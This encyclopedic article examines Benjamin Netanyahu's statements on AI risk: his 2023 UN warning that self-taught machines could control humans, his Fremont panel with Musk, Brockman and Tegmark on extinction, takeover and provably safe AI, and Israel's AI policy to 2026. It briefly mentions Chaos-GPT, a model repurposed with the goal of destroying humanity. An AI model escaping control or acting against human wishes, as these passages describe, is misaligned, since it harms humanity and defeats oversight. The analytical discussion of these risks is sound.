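# Benjamin Netanyahu and other Israeli prime ministers on the risks of artificial intelligence

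## Background, and Netanyahu's warning to the United Nations in September 2023

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's longest-serving prime minister, gave two public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in one week in September 2023. On 18 September he discussed AI in California with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the physicist Max Tegmark. Four days later he warned about it again at the end of his speech to the United Nations General Assembly.

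Israel has had three prime ministers since 2021. Netanyahu, in power since 2009, lost the office on 13 June 2021 to Naftali Bennett, a former software entrepreneur. Bennett's coalition partner Yair Lapid took over on 1 July 2022 and served until Netanyahu returned on 29 December 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI widely discussed, on 30 November 2022, Bennett had been out of office for five months and Lapid had four weeks left leading a caretaker government, so neither man governed while AI risk was a topic that prime ministers had to address.

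A fourth may soon follow them. Netanyahu lost his majority in the election of 27 October 2026, as Scheer reported in *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government* (2026), and President Isaac Herzog asked Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of the armed forces, to form a government. On 6 December Eisenkot told Herzog that he had done so, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026). The Knesset, Israel's parliament, has yet to approve his government. Eisenkot's bloc holds only 47 of the 120 seats, and i24NEWS's *How can a 47-seat coalition win in a 120-seat Knesset?* (2026) put the vote on Thursday 10 December at the earliest. Netanyahu stays in office until a new government wins that vote, under Israel's Basic Law, according to EconoTimes' *Eisenkot’s Proposed Government Faces Knesset Confidence Vote* (2026).

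Two short texts had shaped the AI debate that Netanyahu joined in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed the letter, but the labs did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning.

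Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a term that also covers the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Many of the signatories had in mind a catastrophe caused by loss of control, in which developers build a superintelligence that acts against human wishes and that people can no longer correct or stop. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

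### The AI passage, step by step

Most of Netanyahu's speech of 22 September 2023 was about a peace agreement with Saudi Arabia, which he believed was close, and Iran, which he accused of trying to wreck it. He opened with Moses giving the people of Israel a choice between a blessing and a curse. Near the end, he presented AI as another case of that choice and called its rise "perhaps the most consequential development of our time".

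Netanyahu's argument starts from speed. He told the Assembly that humanity took centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, but "may have but a few years" to adapt to AI (Fox News, 2023). Farming took thousands of years to spread, though his argument depends little on the exact dates. He was comparing how long societies took to adapt in the past with how long they will have to adapt to AI. If people still adapt at anything like the old pace, a deadline of a few years will catch them unprepared, which makes the rest of the passage urgent. Netanyahu offered no evidence for the deadline beyond the remark that AI was "progressing at lightning speed".

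He then listed five dangers: damage to democracy, the manipulation of minds, mass job losses, more crime, and the hacking of the systems on which modern life depends. He said without qualification that these dangers "are before us". All five involve people or companies using AI in ways that harm others, and none requires a machine with aims of its own.

He ranked AI-driven wars above all of these but described them more tentatively, calling their eruption "potential" and saying they "could" reach an unimaginable scale. He did not say how AI would start a war or make one larger. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described a mechanism to the Assembly on the same day. According to the official summary, the United Nations' *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, he said that armed forces can deploy autonomous weapons almost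 instantly, which sharply cuts the time leaders have to decide and upsets the assumptions behind deterrence.

Netanyahu then said that behind the wars there "perhaps" looms an even greater threat, once the stuff of science fiction: "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". A serving head of government was warning the whole Assembly about loss of control, and he made a strong claim about its severity by placing it above war on an unimaginable scale.

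The sentence commits Netanyahu to very little about how likely a machine takeover is. "Perhaps" can mean that the threat may not exist, or only that it may not be greater than war. "Could" makes it a possibility, and "eventually" leaves the date open, although moments earlier he had given humanity a few years to adapt. He gave no probability, did not explain why machines that teach themselves would end up in control of anyone, and did not mention extinction. Someone who puts the chance of a machine takeover at one in a hundred over the next century could have said the same sentence, and so could someone who expects it within the decade. Such hedging is reasonable when experts disagree as widely as they did in 2023, and the extinction statement also referred only to a risk. But the sentence does not show that Netanyahu thought loss of control was probable.

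Netanyahu gave more room to the benefits of AI than to its dangers. Of the roughly 520 words he spent on AI, about 180 describe benefits and about 80 describe dangers, including wars and control by machines. He asked his audience to imagine medicine that prevents disease long before it strikes, lives longer by decades, robots that help care for the elderly, an end to traffic jams, education fitted to each person, boundless clean energy and the exploration of space. He joked that it sounded like a John Lennon song. Shortly after naming job losses as a danger, he listed automated factories among the benefits because they would help end hunger and want. He did not say how the workers they replaced would share in the abundance.

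He appealed to other governments twice. Immediately after describing the dangers, he said that the leading nations, "however competitive", must deal with them quickly and together. After describing the benefits, he called on world leaders to shape the coming changes responsibly and ethically, so that AI brings more freedom, prevents wars and lengthens lives. In the speech he set out these aims but proposed no institution, treaty or rule, and no meeting at which governments might draft one. He also did not name anything that Israel would do or refrain from doing.

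Between the two appeals, Netanyahu said that a handful of nations will lead the development of AI "for good or bad", and that Israel is already among them. He then spoke only of the good, and was confident that Israeli AI would help all humanity. This does not fit well with his warning. If machines may one day escape human control, the leading countries are the ones whose AI development may need restraint, but he did not apply that conclusion to Israel.

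Press accounts differ on how much of the speech was about AI. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Netanyahu touts prospects for an agreement with Saudi Arabia* that AI took up the last six of 25 minutes, or 24 per cent. Fox News said it took up the "latter half". The length of the text favours the lower figure. The final stretch is about 650 words, including the closing lines, which return to Moses and Iran. Over six minutes, that is a little over 100 words a minute, a normal pace for a speaker who pauses for effect, while over half the speech it would be about 50, which is implausibly slow. The official United Nations summary has four paragraphs on the speech and gives AI only the closing sentence. That sentence includes the call to act quickly and together but omits both the wars and the machines that control humans.

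### Other leaders at the same session, and the reception

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that when he mentioned AI in his 2017 speech to the General Assembly, only two other leaders used the term. In 2023 dozens did, and like Netanyahu, Guterres and President Joe Biden talked about control. Guterres warned that generative AI might lead "into more danger than we can control". Three days before Netanyahu spoke, Biden told the Assembly that people must govern the technology, "not the other way around, having it govern us".

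Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, went further than any of them when he spoke on the same day as Netanyahu. He told the Assembly that AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and that some of the people working on it think it is only a few years away. He traced the main risks to "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", and said many argue that the makers of these systems can neither explain nor predict what the systems do. That comes close to a reason why control might fail, and Netanyahu's speech gives none. Dowden also rejected a pause, because he did not believe anyone could "hold back the tide", and named a specific next step, the AI Safety Summit that Britain was to host that November. The United Nations summary toned down his speech too, quoting him on AI as a "democratizing tool" and leaving out superintelligence.

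Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, took the opposite view of the danger. He complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and described six Maltese pilot projects that use AI in areas from health care to traffic management. Yet he too wanted global action and closer international cooperation. The two leaders disagreed about whether machines might take over but asked for much the same remedy, which suggests that a general call for cooperation commits a leader to little.

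Other speakers were more specific. Gaston Browne, prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, urged a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, according to the United Nations summary. Spain's Pedro Sánchez offered to host a future international AI agency. Guterres named possible models for such an agency, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He also promised to appoint an advisory body on AI within the month. The danger Netanyahu described was among the more serious raised at the session, but he was among the vaguer speakers on what he wanted governments to do.

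Most reporters were more interested in Saudi Arabia than in AI. UN News headlined its report *Israel on the cusp of historic peace with Saudi Arabia* and covered AI in a short section towards the end. JTA noted that the AI passage largely repeated what Netanyahu had told Musk earlier in the week. Fox News devoted an article to the passage and discussed it alongside a study from the Center for AI Safety, which lists an AI race between nations as one of four paths to catastrophe. The same article reported that Netanyahu, back from the United States, wanted to make Israel "No. 3" in the world in AI.

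In *Did Benjamin Netanyahu turn AI into a nuclear weapon?*, an analysis for the Jerusalem Post, Jaffe-Hoffman took his central message to be that the world should handle the future development of AI with due caution, as it would any weapon. Netanyahu invited the comparison with nuclear weapons by mentioning the curse of a nuclear Iran and the perils of AI two sentences apart in his closing lines. The comparison fits his fear of AI-driven wars reasonably well. It fits loss of control poorly, because a weapon is used by whoever holds it, while the last and gravest danger he described involves machines that nobody controls.

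### AI in his other speeches to the Assembly

Seven years earlier, Netanyahu had presented AI to the same audience as something Israel could offer. In the 2016 speech, printed in The Algemeiner's *Full Transcript of Prime Minister Netanyahu’s Address*, he told delegates that many of their governments sought to benefit from Israeli ingenuity in farming, health, water, cyber and "the fusion of big data, connectivity and artificial intelligence". That is the only mention of AI in the speech. He also discussed the danger of hacking, but as a market for Israel. He said Israel, with 0.1 per cent of the world's population, had drawn about 20 per cent of global private investment in cybersecurity the year before, and could help any country whose banks or power grids were under attack. In 2023 he listed hacking among the five perils but did not offer help.

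Fifteen days after the 2023 speech, Hamas attacked Israel, and the war that followed dominated Netanyahu's next appearances. In 2024 he referred explicitly to the previous year's speech. The official text, *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly* (Netanyahu, 2024), returns to Moses, the blessing and the curse, and the map he had held up, but does not repeat the warning about AI. He mentioned AI twice, once as a field in which Israel and Saudi Arabia could cooperate, and once in a joke that an age of AI might cast doubt on King Solomon's saying that there is nothing new under the sun, but there was certainly nothing new at the United Nations.

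Netanyahu mentioned AI once in his 2025 speech, according to the text in Jewish Virtual Library's *Prime Minister Netanyahu's 2025 UN General Assembly Speech* (2025). He said that Arab and Muslim leaders who work with Israel will gain ground-breaking Israeli technologies in medicine, agriculture, water, "defense and AI" and other fields. The official United Nations summary of the speech omits AI. War is an obvious reason for him to have dropped the warning, but it explains less well why, on two of the three occasions when he did mention AI, he presented it as a benefit of friendship with Israel, much as he had in 2016.

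The evidence is weaker for Netanyahu's 2026 speech, which he gave on 24 September, 33 days before the election. *Full text* (Wisch-Ray, 2026) reproduces his office's transcript, which opens with Iran's nuclear programme and the war of 1967. *Benjamin Netanyahu's UN speech fails to land in Israel* (Helm, 2026) describes a 40-minute address that attacked Turkey, Qatar, France, Britain and Syria. Eichner wrote in *Netanyahu fought Israel’s case at the UN* (2026) that it offered "no vision or hope" and seemed aimed mainly at Netanyahu's political base. The introduction to NEWSru.co.il's Russian translation, *Мы поднялись и сражались как львы* (2026), lists the main themes as Iran and its allies, the attack of 7 October, Gaza, the accusations against Israel, and criticism of Qatar, Turkey and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. AI is not among them. It is certain that Netanyahu did not repeat the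 warning in 2024 or 2025, but only likely that he did not in 2026, because a list of main themes could easily omit a minute or two on another subject.

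## Netanyahu's conversation with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Max Tegmark

Netanyahu held the discussions on 18 September 2023 at Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California. He spoke with Musk alone for about 36 minutes and then, after a break, with Musk, Brockman and Tegmark for another 50. The livestream on Musk's social network X had 700 to 800 viewers, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk accuses George Soros of wanting ‘destruction of western civilization’* (2023), whereas All Israel News' *Watched by over 20 million people, Netanyahu tells Musk that override clause* put the audience in the millions. The larger figure probably includes people who saw a recording.

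Almost everyone in the audience belonged to Netanyahu's delegation. *Netanyahu speaks with Elon Musk about AI and anti-Semitism* (Helm, 2023) reported that hundreds of people protested outside. Many Israelis opposed Netanyahu's plan to curb the powers of the courts, and Musk told Netanyahu that people at Tesla had criticised him more for this interview than for any other. Critics also accused Musk of tolerating antisemitism on X, and he had threatened to sue the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group. Netanyahu urged him to fight antisemitism within the limits of free speech but did not criticise him. Jewish Insider's *Seeking partnership with Musk, Netanyahu treads lightly on antisemitism* (2023) cited sources in Netanyahu's office who said he wanted Musk to invest in Israel, ideally in a research center in Beersheba. Netanyahu therefore had reason to flatter Musk, so his compliments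 that day are weak evidence of what he thought about AI.

### A scheme in three tiers

Netanyahu told Musk that he had come for ideas because on AI "there's really no one to look at", whereas when he reformed Israel's economy he could look at what successful countries had done. He still brought his own scheme, which has three tiers, each with its own means of control (Rev's transcript, *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism*).

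Under Netanyahu's plan, like-minded states, by which he meant technologically able and mostly democratic countries, would first agree on a code of ethics and a code of conduct. He called this "pretty easy" and gave civil aviation as a precedent. The comparison is too optimistic, because every country loses when planes crash, so safety rules put none at much of a disadvantage, but a rule that slows one country's AI companies helps their competitors elsewhere, even in friendly countries.

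Netanyahu used nuclear weapons as a precedent for restraint between rival powers. He argued that treaties had not controlled these weapons and that mutually assured destruction had kept the peace for 75 years, because neither side attacks when both would be destroyed. With AI he expected "mutually assured chaos", in which one power strikes, the other responds, and a runaway chain of events follows until "everybody loses". He thought fear of that outcome might also persuade the great powers to accept a code of conduct.

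Netanyahu thought the last tier was the hardest. It contains rogue states, crime syndicates, runaway corporations and even individuals, like a James Bond villain on his island. He had no answer for them and asked Musk whether the other tiers could "police the planet".

Deterrence works on a government that can foresee retaliation and has something to lose. It is a reasonable answer to AI-driven war if the victim can tell who attacked, which is harder with a cyberattack than with a missile. It does nothing about an AI system that has escaped control, because the system has no cities to lose and the government whose engineers built it never decided to attack anyone. Deterrence could even make an escape more likely, because a government that fears attack will hurry to match its rival's systems. Netanyahu saw these as separate dangers, since he introduced mutually assured chaos as something beyond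 a machine takeover. But no tier of his scheme deals with a takeover, and at the United Nations four days later he ranked that danger above war.

Musk had already tried an argument in China that fits the takeover better. Western leaders kept telling him that regulation was pointless if China did not regulate as well, so he told senior Chinese officials that a powerful enough superintelligence, built without care, could be "in charge of China instead of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to restrain its own developers even if it has no foreign rivals. However, it will not persuade leaders who trust their engineers to keep control. Musk said that the Chinese saw merit in regulation and acted immediately, but he did not say what they did. Netanyahu later praised the approach on the panel and said that talks with other powers should appeal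 to "their self-interest".

### Heat, uranium and downloadable models

Musk answered the question about bad actors by saying that a superintelligence would run in enormous data centers, which an infrared camera in space would detect by their heat. He said a data center that draws 100 megawatts of electricity gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, which is correct because almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. But governments could tell from the heat only that a site uses a lot of power, not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or streaming films, so they would still need inspectors or some way to track the chips.

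Netanyahu, who has spent much of his career trying to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, compared building AI to building one. A bomb requires scientists, who fit in a small room, and enriched uranium, which requires plants that outsiders can trace. In AI, compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems, plays the same role as the enrichment plants. He concluded that there is "a definable universe, a small one actually, of capable actors in AI", and called this good news. A few minutes earlier he had dismissed the role of treaties, but much of what the world knows about enrichment plants comes from inspectors who work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

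His conclusion also went further than Musk's answer. He had asked about criminals and lone individuals, but Musk had discussed only superintelligence, adding that AI covers a wide range of simpler systems. Those systems are much harder to police because a trained model, unlike uranium, is a file that anyone can copy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a paper from the same month, gave two early examples. Meta shared a powerful language model with academic researchers, and within a week someone had leaked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An anonymous hacker turned another freely available model into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity.

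By late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the strongest public ones. Both comparisons therefore mostly fail for the bad actors in Netanyahu's last tier. A gang or a small state can run a very large model on a server that draws about ten kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of the power in Musk's example, and gives off too little heat for a satellite to detect. Musk's claim holds up better for the case he had in mind, since training a new frontier model still takes a huge site. Governments can find the companies that build the strongest systems, but once a company publishes a model, they cannot trace or recall the copies.

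### Jobs, monopolies and the have-nots

The second conversation, which Rev's *AI Safety Panel* reproduces, was broader. Netanyahu asked early on what AI would do to the job market, with Hollywood's writers and actors already on strike. He said the others could comfort him by saying that past revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed, "but do you really believe that now?" Brockman called the answer "far from obvious", because earlier machines had mostly taken over mechanical work and AI was taking over creative work. He accepted that AI might eliminate many more jobs than it created.

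Netanyahu described himself as a "free market guy" who had helped liberate Israel's economy. The case for free markets depends on competition keeping companies in check and on most people being able to earn a living from their work, and he thought AI endangered both. The investor Peter Thiel had told him that business was all about scale and monopoly, and Netanyahu had replied that the state must step in at some point to protect competition. In his view, AI was now creating trillion-dollar companies almost overnight and concentrating wealth and power in ever fewer hands. If it also destroyed more jobs than it created, governments would have to guarantee a decent living to people who could add nothing to the economy.

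That is a large concession from a politician with his record, though he named no tax, benefit or competition law to put it into practice. He expected there would "probably" be enough money. Much of it would presumably have to come from the companies whose power worried him, and he did not discuss how a government would make them pay.

He had a similar worry about countries. AI needs big data, compute and talent, which only a few countries have. Israeli inventions such as drip irrigation and the camera pill had benefited everybody, he said, but AI could widen the gap between haves and have-nots and cause "tremendous instability". Brockman replied with universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, which OpenAI was studying and which might or might not work. This hardly addresses the gap between countries, because a government with no AI industry to tax would struggle to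 fund such payments, and nobody on the panel proposed that rich countries fund them. Netanyahu himself wanted Israel to be one of the top three countries in AI.

Musk was more cheerful, saying that in the best case everyone would have a "universal high income" and life would resemble heaven, where nobody needs to work. Netanyahu asked him, "You want this world?" and later explained his doubt with the story of Eden. Since people lost paradise and had to toil, he said, they have defined themselves by struggle, and abundance would take that away. Money alone would therefore not settle his worry about jobs. Musk admitted that he might be "a bit frustrated" in such a world himself.

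### The argument about extinction

Tegmark thought that the discussion of unemployment overlooked something worse. People might have no jobs "because there are no people anymore". He described two ways this could happen. Machines more intelligent than humans could take control, as humans had done at the expense of the Neanderthals. Or people could give control away gradually, because companies that replace workers with machines outcompete those that do not. He thought the same applied to armies and eventually to countries that replace their prime ministers.

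Netanyahu first replied by confessing to be "a species", according to the transcript, which is probably a mishearing of "speciesist", someone who puts their own species first. He cited a Jewish saying that the poor of your own town come before the poor of other towns, and said he was vitally interested in preserving humanity. He then said that extinction was "not really" the problem, but asked Tegmark why he thought people were in danger of it.

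Brockman spoke instead, and the conversation turned to brain implants. When Tegmark was about to move on to what it means to be human, Netanyahu brought him back to superintelligence. "You are assuming", he said, that superintelligent machines will outpace humans by orders of magnitude, will not necessarily value human existence and will "basically program us out". Tegmark agreed that this was the danger, and said it would be dumb to create something that was much more powerful than people and did not share their goals.

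Netanyahu's summary was accurate, and "assuming" was a fair word, because Tegmark had explained why a superintelligence with other goals would be dangerous but had said little about why its goals would differ from ours. Brockman doubted that they would. He cited a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips, and said that language models were developing differently because they understand nuance and common sense. This answers only part of the worry, since a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Musk took hope from the human brain, where the clever cortex works to please the more primitive limbic system. But the cortex and limbic system share a body and die together, whereas an AI need not depend on people in that way.

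Netanyahu never said whether Tegmark had convinced him. He asked for the argument twice and restated it, which is good evidence that he understood it and was interested, but is not evidence that he believed it.

Netanyahu said early in the conversation that Tegmark's book raised the question of whether human or machine intelligence would spread into the cosmos, and added: "I'd like to think we have about six years for that." He was putting off a "big philosophical question", whether machines should succeed humans, so that he could get to jobs. Some readers took him to mean that AI would transform the world within six years, but "I'd like to think" makes the figure a hope, or perhaps a joke.

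There is also confusion about what Brockman predicted. In All Israel News' *'2030 is when the merge happens,' OpenAI president tells Netanyahu*, he appears to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, for 2029 and a merger of humans and machines for 2030. Brockman gave no dates of his own. The quotations in the same article show that he was summarising the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose foresight he had just praised. Musk, not Brockman, called the forecast "almost exactly right". The panel transcript attributes part of this summary to Tegmark and has "2030s" for the merger, but that part continues Brockman's sentence, so he probably said it.

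### Provably safe AI

Tegmark proposed keeping control of machines smarter than people through formal verification, which means giving a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a program meets a stated specification. On stage he showed Netanyahu a technical paper, evidently the one he had written with Omohundro. In their plan, people write the specification with help from AI. A neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to do the task. Because nobody can easily read what such a network has learned, AI then rewrites that knowledge as ordinary code and produces a proof that the code meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, and computer hardware blocks any powerful code without one.

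The plan lets people use an AI they do not trust, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a 300-line program can quickly check a finished one. Tegmark told Netanyahu that however clever the AI is, "it can never do what's provably impossible".

Netanyahu asked, "How do you know that the proof is not disputable?" Tegmark answered that anyone can check each step of a proof, even one they could not have found themselves. Netanyahu then wondered whether mathematics might change, and whether people might one day encounter "alien mathematics". Tegmark said that he did not need to rule this out. He added that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that some true statements have no proof within a given system, matters when infinities are involved, whereas computers are finite. Brockman partly agreed with Netanyahu,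 and warned that a proof about a computer helps only if the mathematical model of that computer is correct.

Brockman's version of the doubt was the stronger one, because a valid proof can rest on a wrong description of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". In December 2023, Tegmark set a harder standard in *Provably Safe AI*, saying that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics rule the harm out. Proving that requires a sound model of the physical surroundings, and such models "remain challenging to construct", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

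Verification also has limits on finite computers. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system will fail on some cases that are too complex for it, however much computing power it has. Tegmark could reply that people should build only systems they can prove safe. That would be prudent, but a developer who ignored the rule might build a more capable system, so the plan depends on hardware makers everywhere enforcing it.

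Writing the specification may be the hardest part. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". They concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. AI has made progress on well-specified tasks. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write both the code and the proof for 82 per cent of test problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and for 27 per cent in Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, machine-checked a 17-million-line proof found with AI and got no errors. This shows that people can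 trust a proof too long for anyone to read, but not that anyone can define "safe" as exactly as mathematicians had defined the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether to pause

Unlike Brockman, Tegmark had signed the pause letter. He now suggested treating the most powerful AI systems like new drugs, which a company may sell only after persuading experts that they are safe. Netanyahu asked whether regulators or legislators would set the standards. Tegmark replied that scientists approve drugs in Israel, not members of the Knesset. Musk also wanted a regulator, which he compared to a referee. Drug approval is a looser test than the proofs Tegmark had just recommended, because a clinical trial yields only statistical evidence. A failed trial also harms a limited number of patients, whereas the harm from an AI system that escaped during testing might not be contained.

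Brockman thought the letter was misdirected, because OpenAI had not planned to train GPT-5 in the six months it covered. Tegmark later asked him what would make OpenAI stop, and how it would resist commercial pressure to carry on. Tegmark said that a promise to slow down is more convincing if the car has brakes. Brockman did not name a criterion for stopping, but answered that safety and profit mostly go together, since customers hate systems that make things up. His main exception was privacy. OpenAI had wanted to keep records to investigate misuse, but business customers wanted it to delete their data at once. He said that a rule for all companies would help, which is a good argument for regulation.

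Netanyahu was blunter about the pause: "It's not going to happen." He was not sure that anyone could even slow AI down. He was right about the pause. It "never materialized", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, and the race between companies intensified. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported in June 2023 that Musk, who had signed the letter, had never expected anyone to agree to it. Tegmark said on the panel that he had not expected an immediate pause either, and that the letter's real purpose was to bring the subject into the mainstream.

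Netanyahu then said that the only thing left was to "accelerate our own efforts". He may have meant efforts to make rules, since minutes earlier he had complained that politics lagged so far behind AI that it was like "having nuclear technology in the stone age". But he moved straight on to Israel's talent and its military AI, "which moves very fast", and this suggests he also meant building AI faster. If so, his conclusion does not follow from his forecast that rivals will not stop. That forecast is a reason to keep up with rivals if the danger is that they win, but if the danger is loss of control, going faster leaves less time to prevent it. Tegmark had just described how such competition could lead people to give control away. The failure of a six-month pause also does not count against approval before release, which Netanyahu neither accepted nor rejected.

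Netanyahu ended with his plan of "first like-minded states, then the world". These states would agree on standards, and on what to keep secret for their security, before talking to other powers. He invited the panel to continue the discussion in Israel with some of their colleagues and a few other leaders, and promised a national AI policy within "a few months".

### Reactions

Reporters' opinions of Netanyahu depended partly on which conversation they covered. Daniel (2023), in *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates*, covered the panel and called him "a remarkably level-headed critic" on jobs and monopolies, but left out what he said about pausing and accelerating. In Israel, Calcalist's *Netanyahu's Musk summit*, which covers only the talk with Musk, dismissed the event as a cliché-filled photo opportunity and complained that he made no effort to promote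 Israel as a center of AI research. He did promote Israel on the panel, joking that AI stands for "America and Israel", and he asked sharper questions there.

Readers of online forums about AI risk were also divided. Some were pleased that a prime minister seemed to take the danger seriously, while others feared that his enthusiasm for competition would speed up the AI race. One commenter with a low opinion of his record expected the Israeli government to do nothing about the danger any time soon.

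## What Netanyahu's government did about AI, 2023 to 2026

Netanyahu promised in Fremont that Israel would have a national AI policy within "a few months". The Ministry of Innovation and the Ministry of Justice published one less than three months later, on 14 December 2023. It set out principles for regulating AI and using it ethically, but left frontier AI, the most advanced systems, for future work. The cabinet did not adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the State Comptroller of Israel, the country's public auditor, found that ministers had still not approved the principles when the audit ended in March 2024. Israel rose in two international rankings because their compilers mistook the document for official policy, according to *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, an analysis by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv.

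The war with Hamas, which began 19 days after the meeting in Fremont, explains only part of the delay. Netanyahu had first ordered a national AI plan in 2018. Hundreds of volunteer experts worked on it for about two years and proposed spending 10 billion new Israeli shekels (NIS), but according to the State Comptroller, no authorized government forum ever discussed their proposals. A second committee recommended spending NIS 5 billion in December 2020, and successive governments approved about a fifth of that in two instalments.

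In the Government of Israel's *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023), Netanyahu's cabinet approved the second instalment, of up to NIS 500 million, seven months before his visit to Fremont. The agencies due to spend the money did not sign the necessary agreement until September 2024. The State Comptroller also found that a national program inherited from the previous government stalled when Netanyahu returned to power, nine months before the war. Meanwhile, Israel fell from fifth to ninth place in the Tortoise index, which ranks countries by their investment, innovation and use of AI.

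### The Nagel committee

According to The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu launched a new committee in April 2025 under Jacob Nagel, a former national security adviser, and it submitted its report on 4 August. The committee recommended spending NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion on a state-owned supercomputer with about 60,000 AI processors by the end of 2029. According to CTech's *60,000 GPUs and global talent*, it also wanted a national language model, tax breaks for AI workers and investors, looser privacy laws and perhaps a civilian nuclear reactor to meet electricity demand. A new 25-person headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office would run the effort.

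The committee called leadership in AI "not a strategic option but an existential necessity". By "existential" it meant that Israel would be in danger if other countries got ahead, not that AI itself would endanger humanity. Fear of falling behind gives a government a reason to build AI faster, but no reason to ask whether it will be safe.

Most of the criticism was about money and competence. CTech complained that the report had no cost-benefit analysis and used the word "serious" eight times. The members were former army and intelligence officers and two computer science professors, with no economists, and the Finance Ministry had not worked out where the money would come from, according to Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b*.

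INSS objected more fundamentally that the committee had chosen status symbols as goals. One was a place in the top five of the Tortoise index, which does not adjust for population, so a small country must spend out of proportion to its size to hold its position. A government can also climb some rankings by publishing documents that it never carries out, as Israel had done by accident in 2023. The other status symbol was the supercomputer. Hospitals and ministries mostly need to run existing models, which takes far less compute than training new ones, and companies are better than governments at training. Although the analysis is subtitled "Rushing Toward the AI Abyss", it warns about misspent money and does not discuss loss of control either.

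### The Directorate and the launch

The cabinet created the National AI Directorate with a budget of NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026, and was supposed to approve a multi-year national plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*. On 12 October 2025, Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who had commanded the army's visual intelligence unit, to lead the directorate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI*. The cabinet approved the National AI Program on 16 June 2026, after the deadline, which would have fallen no later than the end of April if the 120 days began in 2025.

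In the resolution, the government set a target of 100,000 processors and promised a national quantum computer, AI training from school to the workplace, a national AI institute and more cooperation with other countries. Netanyahu said Israel would become a "global AI superpower, just as we did with cyber", according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026).

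Netanyahu launched the national AI program with Askal on Sunday 9 August, according to the date on the Government Press Office's photographs, though some accounts give 10 August, when the first reports appeared. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel launches national AI program, Benjamin Netanyahu vows to become global superpower*, he said that AI would change everyone's life, "much like the Industrial Revolution", and that those who could not keep up would be "left behind". He said the program's goals were to make Israel a "global superpower" in AI and to help its economy. He also said there was a historic window of opportunity, "but it is a very short one". Israel National News' *Netanyahu launches national AI program* (2026) also quotes that line, followed by his claim that Israel was creating the future rather than waiting for it.

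At the United Nations, Netanyahu had warned about AI by contrasting it with the Industrial Revolution and pointing to the shortage of time. By 2026 he was likening AI to the Industrial Revolution and treating the shortage of time as a reason to hurry. In the passages that the two outlets reported, the only danger he mentioned was falling behind. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about the other dangers, since few politicians would dwell on machines that control humans at a ceremony eleven weeks before an election. Still, he presented AI as a race at the launch of his government's main decision on it.

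### How the program compares with Nagel's plan

Askal presented the details at a press conference a few days later. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, published on 18 August, called most of the measures inconsequential and counted this as the fourth national AI plan in seven years. The table compares the program with Nagel's plan, mostly using figures from Globes.

| | Nagel committee, 2025 | National AI Program, 2026 |
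|---|---|---|
| Money | NIS 25 billion over five years | NIS 3 billion for the Directorate in 2026, with no itemized budget |
| Processors | About 60,000, owned by the state | Target of 100,000, of which the state may buy only 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Language model | A national model | A call for proposals, with no developer chosen |
| Researchers | NIS 2 billion to bring back and develop researchers | 100 scientists to return from abroad, of whom three had agreed |
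| Training | NIS 1 billion for high schools and the army | 30 hours of AI lessons a year in the eighth and ninth grades |
| Quantum computer | Not among the main items | A tender with no published budget |

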